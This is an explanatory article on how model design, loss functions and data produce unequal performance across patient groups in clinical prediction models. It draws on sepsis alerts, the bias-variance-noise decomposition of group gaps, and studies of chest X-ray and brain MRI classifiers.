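# How model assumptions, structure and loss estimates produce algorithmic bias in clinical models

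## What algorithmic bias means in a clinical model

Algorithmic bias in medicine means systematically worse results for a group of patients, caused or amplified by how developers design and train a prediction model. The groups may differ by race, sex, age, income or any other trait. Incomplete or faulty medical records also lead to worse results for some groups, and researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the records and how much from the model's design.

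### A sepsis alert and its parts

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop it. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used in the United States. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals run software that scores patients around the clock and alerts staff when a score is high. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model's second version on 198,494 visits to a hospital system in the northeastern United States, with the scores hidden from clinicians.

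The inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. The hospital system trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, each labeled as sepsis or no sepsis. A computer rule based on the Sepsis-3 consensus definition assigned the labels, without a physician reviewing each case. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same model at four other health systems, describes the rule. It looks for a rise of at least two points in a standard organ-dysfunction score around the time of a suspected infection, and it counts an infection as suspected if the patient had a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated is therefore labeled as not having sepsis. Using different definitions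 on the same visits, Dutta and colleagues counted sepsis in 2.9% under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under a definition for public-health surveillance and 1.2% under one for hospital quality reporting.

Developers also choose a hypothesis class, the set of input-output functions the model can represent. Version 1 of the Epic model was a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so it can represent steps, bends and combinations of inputs. Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The change of class may not explain all of the improvement, because those hospitals had also fine-tuned version 2 on their own patients' data.

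Training needs a loss function, a rule that scores how far a prediction lies from the recorded outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes a common choice is log loss. If the model gives probability p, the loss is −ln(p) for a patient with sepsis and −ln(1 − p) for a patient without. A prediction of 0.9 for someone who turns out to have sepsis costs 0.11; a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30. Empirical risk minimization then means picking, from the hypothesis class, the function f with the lowest average loss over the n training patients:

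average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of patient i and yᵢ for the recorded outcome. The formula has no term for groups and counts each patient once.

The finished model produces a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alert.

### Measuring performance

At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged about 4,800 of the 5,832 visits with sepsis in the study by Dutta and colleagues, a sensitivity of 82.4%. It would also have flagged roughly 37,000 visits without sepsis, a false positive rate of 19.3%. Because sepsis is rare, false positives would far outnumber true positives, and only 11.4% of flagged visits would involve sepsis, a percentage called the positive predictive value.

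All three change with the threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) say clinicians should set the threshold by weighing the consequences of each error. For example, acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. Dutta and colleagues reported a threshold of 9 because it best balanced sensitivity against false positives. Van Calster and colleagues reject this kind of statistical rule because it treats the two as equally important. A given score also doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

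The AUROC does not depend on a classification threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.89 in the study by Dutta and colleagues. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it.

The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks agree with observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a model for ovarian tumors had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but the number of malignant tumors was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted risks. The sepsis score has a similar weakness, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

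The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. It can mislead when used to compare groups, because it depends on how common the condition is. A model that assigns everyone in a group the group's average rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.032 where 3.3% of patients have sepsis and 0.021 where 2.1% do, although the model is equally uninformative in both groups.

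A performance gap is the difference between two patient groups in one of these measures, and a fairness criterion typically requires a particular gap to be zero. When outcome rates differ, no model can generally meet all such requirements at once. In any group where a share p has the condition, the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity, where PPV is the positive predictive value. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, used this relationship to show that groups with different rates cannot have equal predictive values as well as equal false positive and false negative rates. In the data of Dutta and colleagues, 3.3% of visits by White patients and 2.1% of visits by Black patients involved sepsis. If sensitivity were 82.4% and predictive value 11.4% for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about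 22% for White patients and 14% for Black patients. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration within each group, equal average scores among people who have the condition and equal average scores among people who do not can hold together only if the groups have equal rates or prediction is perfect. The theorem covers every method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so finding one of these gaps does not by itself show a fault in the model's design.

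Wong and colleagues audited the sepsis alert by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance followed each group's baseline sepsis rate, with no major departures. Dutta and colleagues measured a higher AUROC for Black patients (0.92) than for White patients (0.88). These results are only partly reassuring, because Wong and colleagues' audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROC, none of which gives the share of septic patients the alert misses at the threshold in use. The comparison also relies on a label that leaves out patients who never got treatment.

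### Statistical bias, unfairness and the sources of both

In statistics, bias is the systematic difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. It is one component of a model's error, alongside variance and noise, and implies no unfairness. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical analysis, adopts an earlier distinction by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum between this value-neutral bias and "bias of moral import", meaning unfair discrimination. Either can occur without the other. A model that overestimates everyone's risk by two percentage points has statistical bias but treats all groups alike. A model that gives every patient a risk of 5%, when the true rate is 6% in one half of the population and 4% in the other, is right on average but understates the risk for half the patients.

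Where does the unfair kind come from? Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, sort the sources into three types.

- Data bias arises when the training data do not properly represent a group. Their examples include Face2Gene, software that recognizes Down syndrome from photographs of faces, with an accuracy of 80% for Caucasian and 36.8% for African patients.
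- Measurement bias arises when people label data inconsistently or collect variables inaccurately, as when patients give wrong answers about themselves in a survey.
- Algorithm bias comes from the method itself.

Xu and colleagues discuss this last type only briefly and name two sources. The first is the intrinsic hypothesis, an assumption built into a type of model before training. Logistic regression assumes a linear relationship between the inputs and the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, so it cannot capture a curved one. Body temperature in sepsis is an example, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are warning signs. The second source is the loss function. They write that if it favors one demographic group, training will fit the model better to that group. They do not explain how a loss function comes to favor a group, but this can happen without anyone intending it,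 because an average over patients gives a large group more weight than a small one.

Sources draw the boundaries between these types differently. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, count bad labels as algorithmic bias, including the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need, whereas Xu and colleagues put inconsistent labeling under measurement. Both classifications are defensible, because hospital staff create the records but a developer decides which column to predict. Ueda and colleagues also hold that bias can appear even with representative data, which is the point in dispute.

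### Amplification

A model amplifies a difference between groups when its output shows a larger difference than the recorded data do. Suppose records show that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a condition, and the model receives only group membership as input. Its best predictions are 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B, and these are perfectly calibrated. A decision threshold of 0.5 then classifies everyone in A as positive and everyone in B as negative, which misses every person in B who has the condition. The difference between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the records to 100 in the decisions.

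By the usual standard, no one made a mistake here, because the rule is correct for 60% of each group and no other rule with the same input does better. Calling a random 60% of A and 40% of B positive would preserve the recorded difference but would be correct only 52% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 would make everyone positive and reduce the difference to zero. All three rules use the same data and fitted probabilities.

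Real models have many inputs, which softens the effect without removing it. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, one with race among its inputs and one without. Sensitivity for Black patients was 0.535 without race and 0.432 with it, while for White patients it barely changed, from 0.647 to 0.654. Adding race therefore doubled the gap between them, from 11 to 22 percentage points. Accuracy among Black patients still rose slightly, because the model with race also raised fewer false alarms for them. Overall accuracy was 0.7675 for both models, so it does not reflect these changes. Whether Black patients were worse off depends on whether missed admissions or false alarms do more harm.

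### Does the model add harm of its own?

Many machine-learning researchers would say that a model reflects its data and that better data would fix a biased model. Stinson traces a well-known statement of this view to June 2020, when a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the system had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

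Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, rejects the persistent belief that a model "merely reflects" bias in its dataset. Repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which sensitive traits cause the problem and to have complete labels for those traits and their proxies, which real datasets rarely allow. The architecture, loss function, optimizer and settings such as training length also influence which model training produces. Developers usually choose them to maximize accuracy on a test set, but these choices affect the model's other properties too. For example, models tend to learn rare and difficult features late in training, so stopping early harms patients with those features most. Hooker reports similarly uneven effects from compressing models and from adding noise to protect privacy. She attributes overall harm to both data and design.

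LeCun's thought experiment is compatible with much of Hooker's argument. It shows that different data would have changed the outcome, which Hooker accepts, but it doesn't show whether a different design would have changed it too. However, in most of her examples the design choice hurts a group that was already scarce in the data. A defender of the data view can reply that the choice would have mattered far less if the data had included enough examples of every group.

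Medical researchers are similarly divided. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, agree with Hooker, although they had won an award for work on badly balanced training images. A developer interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* readily agreed that the datasets were biased, but added, "we're using the data we can get". Some other interviewees did not see bias as a problem in healthcare AI at all.

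Stinson thinks the parties often misunderstand each other because "algorithm" can mean pure mathematics, a set of rules for a specific task, or a whole computer system in its social setting. Stinson adopts the second meaning, under which the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another. For example, alphabetical order is fair at a conference registration desk. But when Toronto-area school boards used it to fill online classes and then ran short of teachers, children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Stinson also separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, so finding a bias in the algorithm does not imply that anyone had bad intentions.

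The example closest to clinical modeling is k-means, a standard method that divides data points into k clusters by minimizing their total distance from the cluster centers. Given a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, k-means with two clusters places both centers inside the large group, far from the small one. A modest change to the quantity being minimized gives each group its own center, with no change to the data. Stinson concludes that algorithms themselves can be biased, and says that the habitual choice to maximize average accuracy favors majorities. A reader who uses "algorithm" to mean only the mathematics can accept the k-means result but deny that the algorithm is biased, and instead blame whoever chose the wrong quantity to minimize.

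## Splitting a performance gap into bias, variance and noise

The dispute over data and design is easier to settle for a single model than in general, because a performance gap between two groups has parts with different remedies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) showed how to separate these parts by applying a standard statistical result, which splits a model's error into noise, bias and variance, to each group separately. Bias here means statistical bias.

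### The three terms under squared loss

If a hospital trained the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients, the predictions for any one patient would vary between models. For example, three such models might predict a 10%, 20% and 30% risk of death for a patient whose true risk, given the model's inputs, is 30%.

- Noise is the average squared distance between the true risk and the outcome. The patient either dies (1) or survives (0), so even a prediction of exactly 0.3 misses. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, the noise is p(1 − p), here 0.21.
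- Bias is the squared distance between the true risk and the average prediction. The average is 0.2, so the bias is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01.
- Variance is the average squared distance between the single predictions and their average, here about 0.007.

The three add up to 0.227, which is the expected squared error of the three models on this patient. Averaging each term over the patients in group A, and then over those in group B, gives

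error of A = N(A) + B(A) + V(A)

gap = |[N(A) − N(B)] + [B(A) − B(B)] + [V(A) − V(B)]|

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance. The three differences carry signs, so they can cancel. A gap of zero is compatible with a model that fits one group badly, provided that the other group's outcomes are harder to predict.

A difference in bias means that the hypothesis class suits one group better than the other, as happens with misspecified models. A difference in variance usually arises when a flexible model is combined with a small sample of one group or with inputs that vary more within it. Noise, also called irreducible error, is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups have a disease. In one group, the inputs separate patients with a 10% risk from those with a 90% risk, and the noise is 0.09. In the other, the inputs don't separate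 patients at all, so everyone has a risk of 50% and the noise is 0.25. A blood test that separated the second group equally well would reduce its noise to 0.09.

### What changes for zero-one loss

Audits often use zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, instead of squared distances. The majority vote of the trained models then replaces the average prediction, and a patient's bias is 1 if that vote differs from the best possible answer and 0 otherwise.

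The error is no longer the plain sum of the three terms. Chen and colleagues multiply the variance by −1 for patients on whom the majority vote is wrong, and the noise by a factor that depends on how often the models give the best answer. For the patient with a 30% risk, the best answer is "will survive". If 60% of the models answer "will die", the bias is 1. The variance is 0.4, because 40% of the models disagree with the majority, and it counts as −0.4. The noise is 0.3, and its factor is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so it counts as −0.06. The error is 1 − 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.54.

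Disagreement among the models lowers the error for this patient because some of them get the answer right by accident. If more training data made all the models predict "will die", the error would rise from 0.54 to 0.70. Reducing variance can therefore increase the error for a group that the model usually gets wrong. A similar decomposition holds for false positive and false negative rates.

### When noise differs between groups

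Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it receives additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. For the errors to be equal, the differences in bias and variance between the groups must exactly offset the difference in noise. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so it cannot offset that difference.

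*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing several causal accounts of how groups can differ. The best possible prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance under any of them. When each group has its best predictor, the remaining differences in performance come from how true risk is distributed within the groups. This fits the formula p(1 − p), by which outcomes are harder to predict in a group with many patients near 50% risk than in one where nearly all patients are at very low or very high risk.

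Methods that force a model's error to be equal across groups usually level down, by adding bias or variance to predictions for the group with less noise. Chen and colleagues accept this only if the model is already close to the best possible and nothing more can be measured. They also consider it ethically unjustifiable to equalize errors by randomizing predictions in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

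### A worked example

Suppose that, under squared loss, the error is 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B. Noise is 0.08 in both groups. Bias is 0.01 in group A and 0.05 in group B, and variance is 0.01 in group A and 0.03 in group B. The gap of 0.06 then consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.02 from variance. The table gives invented but plausible results of several remedies, with each error written as noise + bias + variance.

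| Change | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited data, same type of model | 0.08 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.09 | 0.08 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.13 | 0.04 |
| More flexible model, same data | 0.08 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Flexible model and unlimited data | 0.08 + 0 + 0 = 0.08 | 0.08 + 0 + 0 = 0.08 | 0 |
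| New measurement, equally useful in both groups | 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.06 |
| New measurement, useful only in group B | 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10 | 0 |

More data reduces variance but leaves the bias of an unsuitable model in place. That row applies only if the mix of patients stays the same. Adding patients from group B alone would also pull the fitted model toward B, which could lower B's bias and raise A's. A more flexible model reduces bias but has higher variance, because more has to be estimated from the same patients. The change in the last row closes the gap, but the model still fits group B badly.

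The same two errors could also arise if group B's 0.16 consisted of 0.14 noise, 0.01 bias and 0.01 variance. Perfect modeling and unlimited data would then bring A to 0.08 and B to 0.14, leaving the gap at 0.06. An auditor who sees only the total errors, 0.10 and 0.16, cannot distinguish between the two cases.

### Estimating the terms

Variance is the easiest term to estimate. The developer randomly samples patients from the training set, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, trains a model on it, and repeats this many times. The spread of the models' predictions for each test patient estimates the variance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, typically trained 101 models per dataset this way. They warn that cross-validation, which usually produces only a handful of models, becomes unreliable when variance is high.

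In a dataset on reoffending, the models split almost evenly over nearly a quarter of the people, about equally in both racial groups. In a census dataset for predicting income, the models disagreed more about men than about women. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets in fairness research are close to fair after accounting for this arbitrariness. So a gap measured on a single trained model may partly reflect which people happened to be in the training sample.

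A learning curve shows how error falls as training data grow. For each group, Chen and colleagues train models on subsets of increasing size n and fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as patients are added, at a speed set by β, and the error settles at δ. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.13, the error is about 0.16 at 1,000 patients, 0.14 at 10,000 and 0.131 at a million. More data would help a group whose curve is still falling steeply, but not one whose curve has flattened.

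In the census data, the gap between men and women in false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04. The gap in false positive rates was about 0.08 on the full dataset, and the curves show it staying at that level with more data.

These forecasts are fragile. At realistic sample sizes the first term dominates the curve, which makes δ hard to estimate, as Chen and colleagues confirmed on artificial data with a known answer. Two such curves can also cross twice, so the group that is worse off in a small sample may not be worse off in a large one. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried relating a group's loss to its share of the training data with power laws, but small changes in the data altered the fits substantially, so they used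 straight lines instead. However, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that for chest X-ray classifiers the slope of the curve at 50 examples strongly correlates with the final AUROC. That study compared diseases rather than patient groups, which are often smaller and more mixed.

Even a perfect estimate of δ would not separate noise from the bias that remains with unlimited data, because δ contains both. Measuring noise directly requires several patients with identical inputs, to see how often their outcomes differ. With 3 yes-or-no inputs there are only 8 possible combinations, so such patients are easy to find. With 30 there are more than a billion, and almost every patient has a unique combination. If the model gives such a patient a 10% risk and the patient dies, the death may have been bad luck or the prediction may have been wrong,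 and there are no identical patients whose outcomes could help show which.

Estimation methods get around this by assuming, for example, that patients with similar inputs have similar risks. The results depend heavily on the method. For men in the census data, one method estimated the noise at between 0.001 and 0.040, and another at between 0.10 and 0.19. Both estimated more noise for men than for women, so the direction of the difference was more certain than its size.

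Comparing two models on the same inputs avoids the need to estimate the noise, which is the same for both and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Suppose a logistic regression has an error of 0.16 in group B and a variance of 0.03, and a set of decision trees has an error of 0.13 and a variance of 0.04. The trees have 0.01 more variance but 0.03 less error, so their bias is 0.04 lower. The comparison doesn't show how much bias the trees still have. The cancellation is exact only for squared loss, although Chen and colleagues present it as general. In their formula for zero-one loss, the factor multiplying the noise depends on the model.

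### Deaths in intensive care

Chen and colleagues tried their method on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They selected 25,879 adults who had stayed more than 48 hours and used the clinical notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in the hospital. Their model, a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, had an AUROC of 0.81. It dates from 2018 and is simple by current standards.

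The error differed between the five self-reported ethnic groups by more than chance would explain. It was highest for patients recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. Group size does not account for this order, since White patients made up 71% of the sample and did not have the lowest error. Mortality accounts for some of it, because a rare outcome usually gets harder to predict as it becomes more common, and 18.4% of patients in the "Other" group died, against 10.3% of Hispanic patients. But Black patients had a very different error from Hispanic patients, even though their mortality was nearly the same, at 10.9%.

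As the training set grew, the error fell in every group and seemed to level off, and some of the gaps narrowed. Chen and colleagues then used software to sort the notes into 50 topics by vocabulary and find the kinds of patients for whom error rates differed most between groups. Among cancer patients, the error rate was 0.12 for Hispanic, 0.19 for White, 0.22 for Asian, 0.25 for Black and 0.30 for "Other" patients. More training data did not reliably reduce these errors, so the researchers recommended adding new inputs for cancer patients, such as laboratory results and more detailed histories.

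That recommendation treats the remaining error as noise, but the error of a badly fitting model would level off too, and a logistic regression on word counts may well fit badly. The range from 0.12 to 0.30 also calls for caution. The cancer topic had one of the largest differences among the 50 topics, and selecting extremes tends to exaggerate them. The dataset contained only 832 Hispanic patients, so a test set of one-fifth would include about 166, and only some of those had cancer.

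In the study's supplement, the differences between groups look less pronounced for all patients together. The 95% confidence intervals for the false negative rate overlapped for every group except Asian patients, for whom the model missed fewer deaths and raised more false alarms. Many of the intervals for the false positive rate also overlapped. The model may therefore have missed deaths at similar rates in four of the five groups.

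### Where the additional data come from

The learning curves assume that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. A hospital that has used all its own records must get more from other hospitals, whose patients and recording habits differ. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding such data can lower accuracy both overall and in the worst-served group. *When More is Less* (2023) reports the same for chest X-rays. Adding a second hospital's images reduced accuracy in the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the model was tested at that second hospital.

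Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients, but accuracy for "Other" patients fell almost every time. Averaged over hospitals, the best choice of additional data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

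Choosing data with a larger share of the group, with more of its patients, or from a more similar hospital did not reliably lead to an improvement. More data from the same source also sometimes hurt performance. In a second database, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black emergency patients by one percentage point and raised it for White ones by 0.8 points.

Small numbers may explain part of this. "Other" patients were about 5% of patients at the hospital where they did worse, or roughly 21 people in a test set of 400, so one changed prediction moves their accuracy by almost five points. Tan and colleagues found one quantity that tracked the changes, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive and the share that actually is. But accuracy can never exceed 1 minus this difference, so some of the correlation follows from how the two are defined.

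If a developer can choose whom to sample, the best mix depends on how much the groups differ. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied two groups that share one linear model. When the inputs relate to the outcome similarly in both groups, it is best to sample more from the group with more weight in the objective and more variable inputs, but more even samples are better when the relationships differ strongly. They also prove that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, with little change in the overall loss.

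### Avoidable underperformance and unequal difficulty

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) uses the decomposition to distinguish two causes of a performance gap. A model may perform worse in a group than the best possible model would, which shows up as bias and variance and is in principle avoidable. Or the task may be harder in that group, so that even the best possible model does worse there, which shows up as a difference in noise.

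When a group has few patients in the training data, any underperformance this causes is avoidable, and it may cause none. If the same rule is best for everyone, being in the minority doesn't make the model less accurate for that group. If the groups need different rules and the model is too rigid to represent both, training favors the majority's rule. A flexible model could represent both, but training isn't guaranteed to find them, especially with few minority patients.

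Alloula and colleagues tested how much a group's share of the data matters by varying it from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. They retrained the last layer of models that had already seen all groups. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the new data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data contained none from that source. The share mattered most for groups that the model already represented internally as distinct. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the angle or type of image raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

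Petersen and colleagues describe two common causes of unequal difficulty. The measurement may be poorer in one group, as with abdominal ultrasound, which gives worse images in obese patients. Or an unrecorded factor may matter more in one group, such as fluctuating hormone levels that affect a diagnosis in women. In either case the remedy is better information, and adding more patients of the same kind will not help. They add that diagnosing a gap is uncertain and that no available method comes with a guarantee.

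### Chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The team trained neural networks to recognize 14 chest diseases in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% and kept the number of images per disease the same for both sexes. Models performed worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. The pattern held for three network designs and in a second collection, CheXpert.

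Some of this underperformance may not be avoidable. For some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men, so a scarcity of women in the training data cannot explain the result. Petersen and colleagues think the task is harder in women, and suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. Human radiologists have the same difficulty, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024).

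Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), a team that includes two of the same researchers, tested the breast-tissue explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* and found little support for it. They removed the breasts by cropping the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. In the NIH images, models recognized pneumothorax better in men whatever the mix of the training data, while in CheXpert they did better in women. When the team trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images.

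Anatomy should have the same effect in both collections, so the cause probably lies in how the NIH collection was assembled. Weng and colleagues suspect label errors, differences in image quality or other differences between the patients, but did not identify which. If they are right, the difficulty that remained after women-only training comes from the NIH records rather than from women's bodies, and better records could remove it.

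### Brain scans

In brain imaging, the share of women in the training data had a different effect. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), Petersen, Feragen and colleagues trained two models to detect Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. One was a logistic regression with four inputs: age, the volume inside the skull and the volumes of two brain regions that shrink in the disease. The other was a neural network with 337,000 parameters that used the whole scan. Each training run used data from 379 people, of whom 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were women.

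The share of women did not significantly affect the logistic regression's performance. The neural network improved for both women and men as the share of women rose, even though each added woman replaced a man. This effect was small and reached statistical significance only in a harder test, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease.

The decomposition offers an explanation. If the same rule works for both sexes but women's scans show it more clearly, replacing men with women lowers the variance for everyone without adding bias. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that women's scans might be more informative because women's symptoms and brain degeneration tend to progress faster once doctors suspect the disease. Their logistic regression did perform better on women than on men, and *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s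 disease detection*, a separate study, reports the difference in its title.

A model with four inputs has little variance to reduce, which would explain why the mix of patients did not affect it. It was also more accurate than the network for both men and women. Because the network was trained on only 379 people, its flexibility probably added more error through variance than it removed by reducing bias.

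## Wrong assumptions about how patient data relate to outcomes

A model is misspecified if a built-in assumption, such as linearity in logistic regression, makes it too rigid to represent the true relationship between inputs and outcome. Training then fits the majority better, and the error for a minority can be large.

### One slope for everyone

Suppose a laboratory value x, scaled so that its average is 0 in both of two groups, predicts a severity score. The score rises by 1 per unit of x for 90% of patients and by 3 per unit for the other 10%. The model assumes one slope b for everyone. If x varies equally in both groups, minimizing the average squared error means minimizing

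0.9(b − 1)² + 0.1(b − 3)²

The minimum is at b = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The squared slope error is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 for the majority and (1.2 − 3)² = 3.24 for the minority, 81 times as large. If x has a variance of 1 and the developer could have used group membership as an input, these two numbers are the groups' bias terms in the decomposition of error. Collecting more patients in the same proportions does not change either number.

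If the input x has the same variance in both groups, the ratio between the two errors depends only on the minority's share of the data. The ratio is 1 when the groups are equal in size, 9 when the minority makes up 25%, and 9,801 when it makes up 1%. Each group's weight in determining the slope is proportional to its share multiplied by its variance in x. If that variance were nine times as large in the minority, the two groups would have equal weight and the slope would be 2.

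Giving the model group membership as a separate input doesn't help here. It lets the line for one group sit higher than the other, but both lines keep the slope of 1.2. The remedy is an interaction, an input formed by multiplying x by a group indicator g, which is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority:

prediction = b₁x + b₂(g × x)

The majority's slope is now b₁ and the minority's is b₁ + b₂. With enough data, fitting gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2, and the bias disappears in both groups.

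### What an interaction costs

The minority's slope is now estimated from the minority's patients alone. If the noise and x both have a variance of 1, a slope estimated from n patients has a variance of about 1/n. In a sample of 1,000 with 100 minority patients, that is about 0.001 for the pooled slope and 0.01 for the minority's own slope. Estimating the minority's slope separately removes a squared bias of 3.24 and adds only 0.009 of variance, so it is much more accurate here. But if the true slopes differed by less than about 0.1, the pooled slope would be more accurate for the minority, despite its bias.

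The variance adds up across inputs. A model with 30 inputs would have to estimate 30 slopes from the same 100 patients, with a combined variance of at least 0.3, even if only one or two of the slopes really differed. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) warns that logistic regression estimates become unstable or don't exist when events are few relative to the number of inputs. For example, if every minority patient who died had a higher laboratory value than every one who survived, a steeper slope would always fit better, so no finite slope would be best. Penalizing large coefficients prevents this but introduces some bias.

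A linear or logistic regression with a group indicator and interactions between that indicator and every input gives the same predictions as a separate model for each group, unless the developer adds a penalty. In practice, the developer therefore has to choose how much of the model the groups should share.

Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, used simulated data to compare ways of modeling two groups whose inputs relate differently to the outcome. The large group had 300 patients, the small group had 100, and there were 30 inputs. Ten inputs affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 1 in the large group, but three of those coefficients were 3 in the small group. A shared model with a group indicator predicted poorly for the small group, and did worse as the large group grew. Separate models predicted well for the large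 group but had too little data for the small one. The best results came from keeping all the interactions between group and inputs, counting each group equally in the loss and penalizing each group's coefficients separately. When the groups had identical coefficients, the simpler methods did about as well.

The same method was less consistent on survey data about suicide risk in *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, where it had the smallest disparities in 10 of 15 comparisons. Separate models had more equal true positive rates in one of the other five, but the study attributes this to their small samples, which reduced the differences between subgroups.

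Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, explain mathematically why sharing a model protects a small group. When a group has few patients, many functions fit its data well by chance, and the majority's data rule most of them out. The drawback is that even the best shared model can have more error than the best separate models. In the example above, if both groups are weighted equally, the best shared slope is 2, which gives each group a squared slope error of 1. Separate slopes would avoid this error.

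### Shared and separate models on patient data

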